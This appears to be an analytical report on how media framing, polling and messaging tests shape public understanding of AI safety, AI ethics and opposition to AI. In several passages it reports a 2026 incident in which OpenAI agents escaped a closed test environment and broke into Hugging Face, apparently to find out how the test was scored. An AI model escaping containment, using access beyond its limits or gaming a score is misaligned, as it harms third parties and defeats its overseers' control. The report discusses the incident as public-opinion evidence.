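News coverage soon turned to the campaign groups. In Fortune, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) introduced readers to two groups "facing questions after the attack". The Verge reported that a few commentators were using the attack to make the whole AI safety movement look dangerous. The last column of the table is a rough guess at how a reader new to PauseAI would place it.

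| Outlet | How it described PauseAI | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune, 13 April | One of the advocacy groups with "grave warnings about AI's risks to society" | AI safety or AI ethics |
| Goldman in Fortune, 15 April | One of two "anti-AI groups" | Opposition to AI |
| Transformer | An "anti-AI activist group" | Opposition to AI |
| The Decoder | A group that protests against advanced AI and considers it a potential threat to humanity | AI safety |
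| The Verge | A group that wants a pause on the most advanced AI until there are proven safeguards | AI safety |
| eWeek | "The PauseAI community" | None |

Fortune gave two different impressions within two days. A reader would not guess from the convenient headline term "anti-AI" that PauseAI accepts the use of existing AI. The Verge stated the group's actual demand in only a few more words.

The Decoder made a different mistake when it first wrote that the suspect was "likely a Pause AI follower". It added PauseAI's denial in a second update the same day. The suspect's posts in a public chat server were weak evidence that he followed the group, especially since the server's moderators had warned him about one of them.

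A commenter on Transformer pointed out that PauseAI rejects the "anti-AI" label and correctly thought that an earlier article had carried a correction. The label also makes Transformer's account of the reaction to the attack unclear. Transformer wrote that "anti-AI normies" had celebrated the attack while "AI safety insiders" had condemned it, but PauseAI also condemned it, so "anti-AI" describes people on both sides.

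The contrast between the advocacy groups and some social media users seems real. The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), and Stop AI, the more confrontational group, also condemned the violence. However, an Instagram user asked where to contribute to a bail fund, and a Reddit user joked about the skill of pouring a good cocktail in such weather.

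However, journalists picked these comments for their shock value, and nobody counted how many users disapproved. The people who posted them may not have opposed AI either, and some may just enjoy seeing a billionaire attacked. Transformer compares their reaction to the online praise for the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

### Poll headlines and poll questions

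Headlines about polls can also misreport worry as opposition or indifference. The table compares two headlines from this year with the questions that pollsters asked.

| Headline | What the pollsters asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore) | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
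| *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) | Is AI likely to drive humanity extinct? Which two issues matter most to you? | Likely 27%; named AI as an issue 6% |

Landymore's majority seems to be the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. Without the "moderate" group, the total falls to 37%. The poll also asked people how large the risk was, not how they felt about it, though someone who sees a moderate risk of human extinction has good reason to be terrified. Common Dreams kept the number in its headline about the same poll but wrote that 63% "fear" AI could end humanity, where Politico had written that they "say" so.

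Jain's headline is wrong in two ways. The phrase "could end humanity" understates the question, which asked whether extinction was likely. "Don't care" goes well beyond the evidence, because people could name only two issues, so a voter who chose the cost of living and health care might have put AI third.

The News International, citing an NBC News poll from March, reported that AI was less popular than Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police. Transformer cited the same poll when it wrote that "more voters feel worse about AI than about ICE". In the poll, 26% of respondents viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, a net score of -20.

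A net score does not show how many people prefer one thing to another. If 40% of voters viewed an agency positively and 55% negatively, its net score would be -15. That is better than AI's score, even though more voters would dislike the agency than dislike AI. AI's score can be lower because more than a quarter of voters gave neither a positive nor a negative view of it. Transformer's version turns a gap between two averages into a claim about how individual voters feel, and a reader could reasonably conclude from it that most Americans are hostile to AI.

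## Does the way a message is worded change what people support?

Yes, but the content of a message seems to matter much more than its vocabulary. A message about jobs gets a different response from one about extinction, and an account of a real incident can persuade people who dismiss a warning. When researchers gave people the same information in different words, opinions hardly changed. Campaigners ran several of the tests, and only some of the tests measured support for a policy.

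### Jobs and children against extinction

The Seismic Foundation worked with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, to find out which messages about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four random messages and chose the most and least compelling. A message scored zero if people chose it as most compelling as often as they chose it as least compelling.

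| Theme | Result | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest score | Everyday |
| Children | High score, with little difference between the three messages | Everyday |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest score | Catastrophic |
| Inequality; mental health | More often chosen as least compelling | Everyday |
| Existential risk | Lowest score | Catastrophic |

The right-hand column, which is not part of the study, shows why the result only partly supports the claim that everyday harms mobilise people better than catastrophic ones. Extinction did worst, but weapons of mass destruction, a standard concern of AI safety, did better than inequality, a standard concern of AI ethics. The results better fit the researchers' other explanation, that people respond to dangers they can easily picture.

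The scores are also relative, and the test did not include a real petition. The gap between jobs and extinction therefore reflects how often people preferred one message to another, not how many more signatures a campaign about jobs would collect.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so the scores for individual messages should be fairly precise. But each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could pull down its average. The mental health theme would have scored about zero without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Better messages about extinction might have raised that theme's score too.

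Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their results when their summary calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The theme came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups. Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt that jobs are the best campaign theme. Participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected political action with the risk to their own job, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

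The researchers believe the extinction risk is real and want laws that reduce it, so they had no obvious motive to make messages about extinction score badly. But they set out to argue for a strategy, and the test supports it less firmly than their conclusion suggests.

### An incident that persuaded where company leaders had not

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see how they react to each part of a script.

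The pro-safety script began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe. It ended with six policies, including a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reporting. In the first round, people supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so support for a kill switch is poor evidence that someone fears extinction.

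To make catastrophe seem plausible, the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for people to download.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, published a brief independent investigation. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

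Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing warnings about future dangers as fearmongering. The incident is also a good introduction to what safety researchers worry about, because it resembles the long-standing problem of systems that chase a good score. Participants might have learned something about AI safety from it that they could not have learned from a list of worried famous people.

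It is less clear what they took from the story. It reminded them of *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but the August script had already mentioned science fiction and Hollywood.

Engagious also made other changes between the rounds. It dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users did not think it applied to them, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. Focus groups are small, and Engagious does not report the number of participants, any scores or a sponsor. It also does not describe a control group that heard the August script without the Hugging Face story. The incident may well have persuaded people, especially as so few already knew about it from the news, but the tests cannot separate its effect from those of the other changes or of a different set of participants.

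Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development and found its arguments weak. Participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or its claim that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. It is unclear who wrote the script, and a company with money at stake might have written a more persuasive one.

### A book event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a much longer message. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and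 after the event.

The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

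People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Ten people are too few to show that the arguments fail with experts, but the pattern is plausible because people who already know an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again.

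The speaker and the host wrote the study, which has no control group. Before the talk, 93% of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who were unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the shift would look larger than it was. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that those who answered both may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker.

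The questions did not cover bias, jobs or any particular law. The event seems to have raised concern about extinction among interested people, but nobody checked whether they left with a better idea of how AI safety differs from AI ethics.

### Describing AI as if it were human

Some critics think the public misunderstands AI partly because people talk about it in human terms. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, objects to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the system has experiences. If such words mislead people, they might also make stories about machines taking over more believable.

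Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. The US National Science Foundation and a South Korean government institute funded the work. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest what to watch or buy). Half of these readers got a version that described the systems in human terms. For example, it said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

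The researchers compared changes in 13 measures of opinion, including fear of losing control over AI, expectations about work and who is to blame for harm. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, they can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the data supported little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

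A further 97 people read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet, a set of articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards, they had a less positive view of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether their fear of losing control changed was inconclusive, and their views on whether AI would replace human workers changed little or not at all.

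An alarming text therefore seems to have made AI look worse overall without clearly strengthening the belief most closely connected with AI safety. However, with a group of only 97 people, the study could have missed an effect. Hou and colleagues also measured confidence in testing and fear of losing control with different questions before and after the reading, which could have produced or hidden a change in opinion. The result about society is firmer because they asked the same question both times.

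They conclude that readers may be more sensitive to substance than to style. That seems right for a single session, but years of reading about machines that "think" could still have an effect.

A larger experiment did find a change in policy support, but it varied the information people received, which is a bigger change than replacing one word with another. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment. The positive information gave people a reason to think well of AI, and made them less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

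### Calming one fear to make room for another

Seismic and Engagious start with everyday harms to get people interested in catastrophe. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, approaches AI from the ethics side. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends drawing people's attention away from catastrophe so that they will think about bias. It advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that AI is not conscious in the way humans are.

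In FrameWorks' focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI could one day take over society seemed reassured by this definition and began to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control. FrameWorks considers this shift useful because it thinks people who see AI as an independent force tend to overlook the human decisions and prejudices that go into it.

FrameWorks Institute ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, comparing participants who read a message with others who read none. Explaining that data come from an unequal society helped people understand that biased AI can harm poor people and communities of colour. The definition alone did not convince people that AI can be biased.

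The evidence that the definition calms existential fears is weaker. It comes mainly from the interviews and from six focus groups with 36 people in total. In a pilot survey of 250 people, respondents also focused less on AI being conscious after reading a definition, but everyone read one, so there was no comparison group. Most of this work also predates the wide use of AI agents.

The reassurance is also misleading. A system does not need to be conscious to escape human control, and no one has established that the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were aware of anything. Some people who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction reasoned that AI could not cause extinction because it has no feelings.

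A campaigner who follows the advice could therefore leave an audience mistakenly believing that AI safety researchers fear conscious machines. FrameWorks warns of a different side effect, that people may conclude a machine without human failings must be objective.

### Changing the label or the messenger

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that presents the same policy to different groups under the names "AI safety", "AI ethics", "AI security" and "guardrails". It is therefore unknown whether removing "safety" from the names of the British and American AI institutes changed what the public expects of them. *Additional data analysis results* describes an older experiment on what Americans count as AI, automation, machine learning and robotics, but those terms name technologies rather than positions in the debate about them.

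A proper test of the labels would need a large sample. If about 60% of people support a policy, researchers need roughly 1,500 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two labels. Testing four labels would take about 6,000 people. A focus group could easily miss a five-point difference.

Conservatives in Engagious's groups distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to specific rules. This is the closest thing to a label effect. They may have been reacting to the word "regulation", or the details may have answered some of their objections. Either way, polling only on "regulation" could underestimate conservative support for particular measures.

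The evidence about messengers is just as limited. Company leaders failed to persuade conservatives in July, which fits CARMA's finding that the public ranks chief executives among its least trusted sources on AI. But Engagious changed the messenger and the evidence at the same time. The conservatives may have distrusted these three men, or they may have wanted an example no matter who was speaking. To find out, researchers could give several groups the same account of the Hugging Face incident, attributing it to a chief executive in one group, a pastor in another and an ethics researcher in a third.

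### From jobs to catastrophe in one message

Campaigners disagree about whether people who join over jobs will come to care about extinction. Even those who do may not understand that the two problems are separate. The Engagious script divides AI's problems into current, emerging and future ones, so an attentive listener could learn from it that job loss is a different problem from losing control of AI.

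That difference is harder to see in the part of the script about policies. The table is a rough guess at which problems each policy would address.

| Policy in the script | Present problem | Larger danger |
|---|---|---|
| The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks | None directly | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control |
| Companies must report incidents | Harm to children, if the rules cover it | Loss of control |
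| Companies must have a kill switch | None | Loss of control |
| Stronger export controls on AI chips | None | Use of AI by hostile states |
| States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Citizens get more say over data centres | Data centres | None directly |

Jobs come first in the script's list of current problems, but none of the policies is designed to protect them. A warehouse worker who starts listening because she fears for her job could end up supporting a kill switch that won't save it. She may have good reasons to want both a kill switch and job protection, but the script encourages her to think of them as parts of one solution.

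*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* goes further in combining the issues. Its organisers asked voters to choose between two visions of AI. 80% chose the one in which humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, power is not concentrated and companies are accountable for harm, while 10% chose fast progress without heavy rules. A voter who cared about just one item in the first vision would probably have chosen it, so the result cannot show whether anyone noticed that it combined several causes.

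One can reasonably argue that voters do not need to distinguish between AI safety, AI ethics and opposition to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and liability for companies, which governments could later use against catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign might instead stop at age limits for chatbots.

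Even if a law went further, checking how a chatbot answers a distressed 14-year-old would not show whether an agent would break out of a closed environment. Somebody has to explain that to the legislators who write the law, even if most people who demanded the law never hear the explanation.

When a message moves from jobs to catastrophe, people probably learn that AI poses several dangers but find it harder to see that these dangers need different remedies. Researchers could test this by asking participants afterwards which of the policies would protect their jobs.

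## Has the range of acceptable opinion on AI shifted, and did that blur the distinctions?

Since 2023, calls to slow AI down have spread from researchers and a few executives to senators and the heads of leading AI companies. Public opinion has changed less, and much of that change had happened by the summer of 2023. Politicians and campaigners show signs of merging AI safety, AI ethics and opposition to AI into one cause, but the public shows fewer.

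### What politicians can say and what people think

The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can support without seeming extreme at a given time. Joseph Overton, who worked at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s to explain to potential donors how an organisation that never votes on a law can still influence policy. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he placed the options on any issue along a line from the least government intervention to the most. The window covers only part of that line at any time. Overton died in 2003, and his colleagues renamed the idea after him.

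The window describes what politicians can say, but Lehman, the Mackinac Center's president, writes in *The Overton Window* that the public sets its limits and that advocates can shift them. The center says politicians occasionally move the window themselves by backing something outside it, but they mostly follow public opinion.

The public's concerns can differ widely from the laws politicians propose. Many people may share a fear for years before any politician proposes a law about it, especially if they rank it below the cost of living. A senator can also propose a ban that most voters have never thought about.

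A wider window doesn't mean that people understand an issue better, either. The Mackinac Center accepts that mistakes and falsehoods can move the window. It cites the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which helped build support for the war.

AI policies are also hard to place on a single line. A ban on superintelligence, compulsory disclosure of training data and a moratorium on data centres all involve more government, so Overton's line puts them near the same end. But AI safety advocates call for the first, AI ethics advocates call for the second, and calls for the third often come from people worried about their electricity bills. Describing AI politics as a window sliding from "less regulation" to "more regulation" treats these groups as one.

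### Public worry rose early, then unevenly

Measuring whether opinion on AI has changed requires asking people the same questions over time. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research mostly from North America and Europe, found a lack of high-quality studies that do this and mixed evidence about whether attitudes were becoming more negative.

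Two pollsters have each repeated a question to Americans about human extinction. Monmouth University (2023) asked how worried people were that AI could eventually threaten "the existence of the human race", and YouGov (2023) asked how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Pew asks whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, and Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good.

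| Pollster | Answer counted | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% (2015) | 55% (January 2023) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
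| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |

In Monmouth University's polls, worry that AI threatens human existence rose by 11 points between 2015 and 2023, while other answers hardly changed. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share expecting thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. If people had only a general worry about AI, and that worry had grown, all three figures should have risen. Many people apparently treated extinction as a separate question before most of today's public argument began.

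Monmouth's interviewers described AI as "computers being able to think for themselves". Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, suggested that this rather frightening definition might have produced more negative answers than in other polls. But Monmouth used it in both years, so it cannot explain the rise. Monmouth closed its polling institute in July 2025, so there will be no third result (Monmouth University, 2025).

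Responses to YouGov's question show that fear of extinction has not risen steadily since. In November 2023, six months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, it was no higher than in April. The share expressing it was 36% in late 2024, according to a survey of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and was back up to 43% by June 2025.

Liberals and conservatives then diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives the share was 44%, almost unchanged from 45%.

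Pew's series jumped 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has been flat since. In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, Tangermann (2026) compared the latest figure with the one from 2021 and wrote that scepticism was "skyrocketing", but the whole increase had happened three years earlier. Pew's question was also worded slightly differently in 2021.

The total stayed flat, but opinion moved in opposite directions in two age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

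Expectations about jobs worsened while general concern stayed the same. McClain and Park found that the share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded a steeper rise, from 56% to 70% in less than a year. Like Monmouth's result, this suggests that one worry about AI can grow without all the others growing too.

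Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey shows a slow rise in how much people worry about AI's effects on their lives and society. Rethink Priorities estimated roughly how likely a random person in a later survey was to be more worried than a random person in an earlier one, where 50% would mean no change. The estimate was 59% for early 2025 compared with April 2023, a modest increase, but only 51% compared with the summer of 2024. Most adults (56%) still worried only a little or not at all.

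Rethink Priorities wondered whether worry was levelling off as people got used to AI, but thought a major AI-related event could raise it again. The 2025 wave and Pew's latest survey both came too early to test this. Pew's survey ended about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

YouGov also asks what effects AI will have on society. More people expected negative effects in June 2025 than in March of that year (YouGov, 2025), and by March 2026 negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 47% to 16% (YouGov, 2026). That September, YouGov reported growing worry in Britain too (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*).

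These results don't support the idea that the public has only recently become concerned about AI. In Politico's poll this September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) describes a similar majority in a May 2023 poll. Gallup's and YouGov's figures both suggest that concern eased around 2024 and early 2025, while Pew's do not. The three pollsters ask different questions, and someone can remain more concerned than excited about AI while deciding that it does as much good as harm.

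### From open letters to a Senate bill

The public warnings followed a different timetable, with long gaps after 2023 and a rush in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute and thousands of signatories | Asked for a six-month pause |
| May 2023 | AI researchers and company heads | Compared the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war |
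| September 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| December 2025 | Senator Bernie Sanders | Called for a pause, mainly because of jobs |
| July 2026 | AI company employees | Published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Called for slower development in an essay |
| September 2026 | Sanders | Proposed a ban on superintelligence |
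| September 2026 | President Donald Trump | Rejected a ban and new guardrails, then signed a voluntary accord with technology companies |

Most of these people do not stand for election. The 2023 letters were attempts to move the Overton window, and do not show that it had moved. Brown explains on an Oxford University ethics blog that Overton saw moving the window as the proper job of a think tank, since almost no politician will support a policy that the public finds unacceptable. A company head who calls for slower development can make it easier for a senator to do the same, but the risk he takes is different because he does not face voters.

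Sanders is better evidence of a shift, because he is a politician and his demands went from a pause to a permanent ban in nine months. But one senator may hold views outside the range of acceptable opinion. To show that the range has moved, we would need examples of candidates in close races who backed a pause and did not lose support as a result.

The newsletter jasmi.news gives an account from inside Washington. In February 2026 its author heard that policymakers were mostly "too paralyzed to act" on AI. By late March they were rushing to design an agenda, and so were trade unions, environmentalists and social conservatives. These are one writer's impressions, partly from private meetings. If they are right, the range of acceptable opinion was already widening months before Amodei's essay and the attack on Hugging Face.

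Amodei's essay in mid-September drew agreement from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors. The Blaze reports that Trump rejected Sanders's ban on the grounds that America should lead the AI race. According to Axios, he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Then, on 29 September, he and six technology executives signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to "self-police".

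The accord is voluntary, so Trump had not accepted the kind of rules he had rejected two weeks earlier. But he may have felt that he could no longer be seen to do nothing. The Mackinac Center distinguishes between an Overton window that shifts and one that expands. Expansion describes this sequence better, because a senator can now propose to ban superintelligence while a president can still oppose any binding limit.

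Public opinion may have made this possible. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, 55% of Americans told Monmouth University they favoured a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In Overton's terms, politicians who now want a regulator are following public opinion. This is harder to say of politicians who want a permanent ban on superintelligence, since CBS News found that very few people want to stop AI completely, though most voters may not equate the two.

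### Merging or separating?

A wider range of acceptable opinion could affect people's understanding in two opposite ways. The positions might merge in people's minds into a general wish to slow AI down, because everyone from an illustrator to a safety researcher can agree on that. Or concrete incidents might make AI safety a recognisable issue of its own by showing people what loss of control looks like.

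| What to measure | If the positions are merging | If incidents are separating them |
|---|---|---|
| Different worries about AI | Rise and fall together more closely than before | Fear of losing control moves on its own |
| Answers in people's own words | Become vaguer, such as "it's all going too fast" | Mention systems escaping or disobeying |
| Support for policies | The same people back every restriction | People favour rules that would have prevented the incident |
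| Politicians' proposals | One measure with many justifications | Different measures for different harms |

The best evidence that the distinctions have blurred is that so many people now agree AI should slow down. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, including 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. CBS News found in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI, and that those who wanted the government to restrict AI were especially worried about jobs.

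We would expect that if the positions were merging, but opinion looked the same before. Pulse had already found in early 2025 that people who worried about one kind of AI risk tended to worry about others. To show that the positions are merging, a pollster would have to find that this link has grown stronger, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The politics of AI offers better support. jasmi.news describes established groups using AI to argue for what they already wanted, so that "because AI" becomes a reason for single-payer healthcare or a tax on billionaires. The Pro-Human Assembly brought many of these agendas together. The newsletter also says that many people its author talks to group OpenAI and Anthropic under "Big Tech" and don't follow the differences between their policies. But it mostly describes politicians and interest groups, who can combine causes for tactical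 reasons while knowing exactly how those causes differ.

Party loyalty could also merge the positions. In the Clearer Thinking survey of October 2025, politics affected how much people worried about inequality and bias, but not how much they worried about superintelligence. YouGov found a gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction, which suggests that this may be changing. If fear of extinction becomes a liberal opinion, some voters may accept or reject both that fear and concern about bias because of who holds them.

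The September polls differ on how far this has gone. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". CBS News, using the same polling company in the same week, found that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship. Perhaps Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry. The Blaze notes that in Politico's poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

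### What an incident might teach

Some pollsters expect people to separate the issues once a danger becomes real. In a discussion published by The Argument, they point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. They also compare AI with abortion. Before *Roe v. Wade* was overturned, polls showed that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans in 2022.

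The automation result is about jobs, so concrete experience may sharpen people's views on any AI issue, not only AI safety. The result would still be evidence against the distinctions having blurred, because voters who simply wanted to slow AI down would have less reason to treat industries differently.

The evidence on loss of control comes mainly from two sources. Engagious found that an account of the Hugging Face attack persuaded people who had dismissed warnings from company leaders. The Existential Risk Observatory suspected that the summer's incidents had helped raise the share of Americans who name AI as a likely cause of extinction.

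Most people in the Engagious groups had never heard of the attack before the researchers told them about it, so it can't have taught the public much. The Existential Risk Observatory's figure rose by ten points this year, but it had also risen by nine points between the two previous surveys, without any such summer, so this year's rise roughly continues the earlier trend. The earlier surveys had about 300 people each, too few to detect a small acceleration.

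The public seems able to distinguish between loss of control and misuse, the two main concerns of AI safety. In CBS News's September poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others.

The strongest evidence against merging comes from people whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed twice in 2026. Their opposition to local data centres rose, but their expectation that AI would harm the country did not. Most repeated polls interview different people each time, so this is unusually direct evidence that one attitude to AI can change while another does not. The survey covers only a few months and ended too soon to capture the events of September.

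The public seems to be adding specific objections to AI more than forming a single one. People may know exactly why they object to a data centre without knowing that there is a field, AI safety, that studies how AI systems escape control.

### Why the dates don't settle it

It is unclear whether the warnings caused the 14-point jump between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in those months, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT and the media wrote far more about AI, either of which could have caused the jump.

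Dates are more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. The pause letter cannot explain why 55% of Americans feared in January 2023 that AI could threaten human existence, because it came out later. But this rules out only one cause, and the rise could have come at any point in the eight years between Monmouth's two polls.

The public can also influence its leaders. Sanders and Trump have pollsters, and a politician who sees that seven in ten voters think AI is moving too fast has a reason to talk about it. Alternatively, leaders and the public may both be responding to the technology. More capable systems give researchers more to warn about and workers more reason to fear for their jobs, so warnings and public worry would rise together even if nobody read the warnings.

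Both hypotheses could be true, each for different people. Those who follow the news closely might learn from the Hugging Face attack that an AI system can break out of a test, while others hear only that AI has done something else alarming. An incident could even lead people to merge the positions. If a campaigner against a local data centre cited the attack at a planning meeting, some of the audience might conclude that runaway agents and water bills are part of the same problem.
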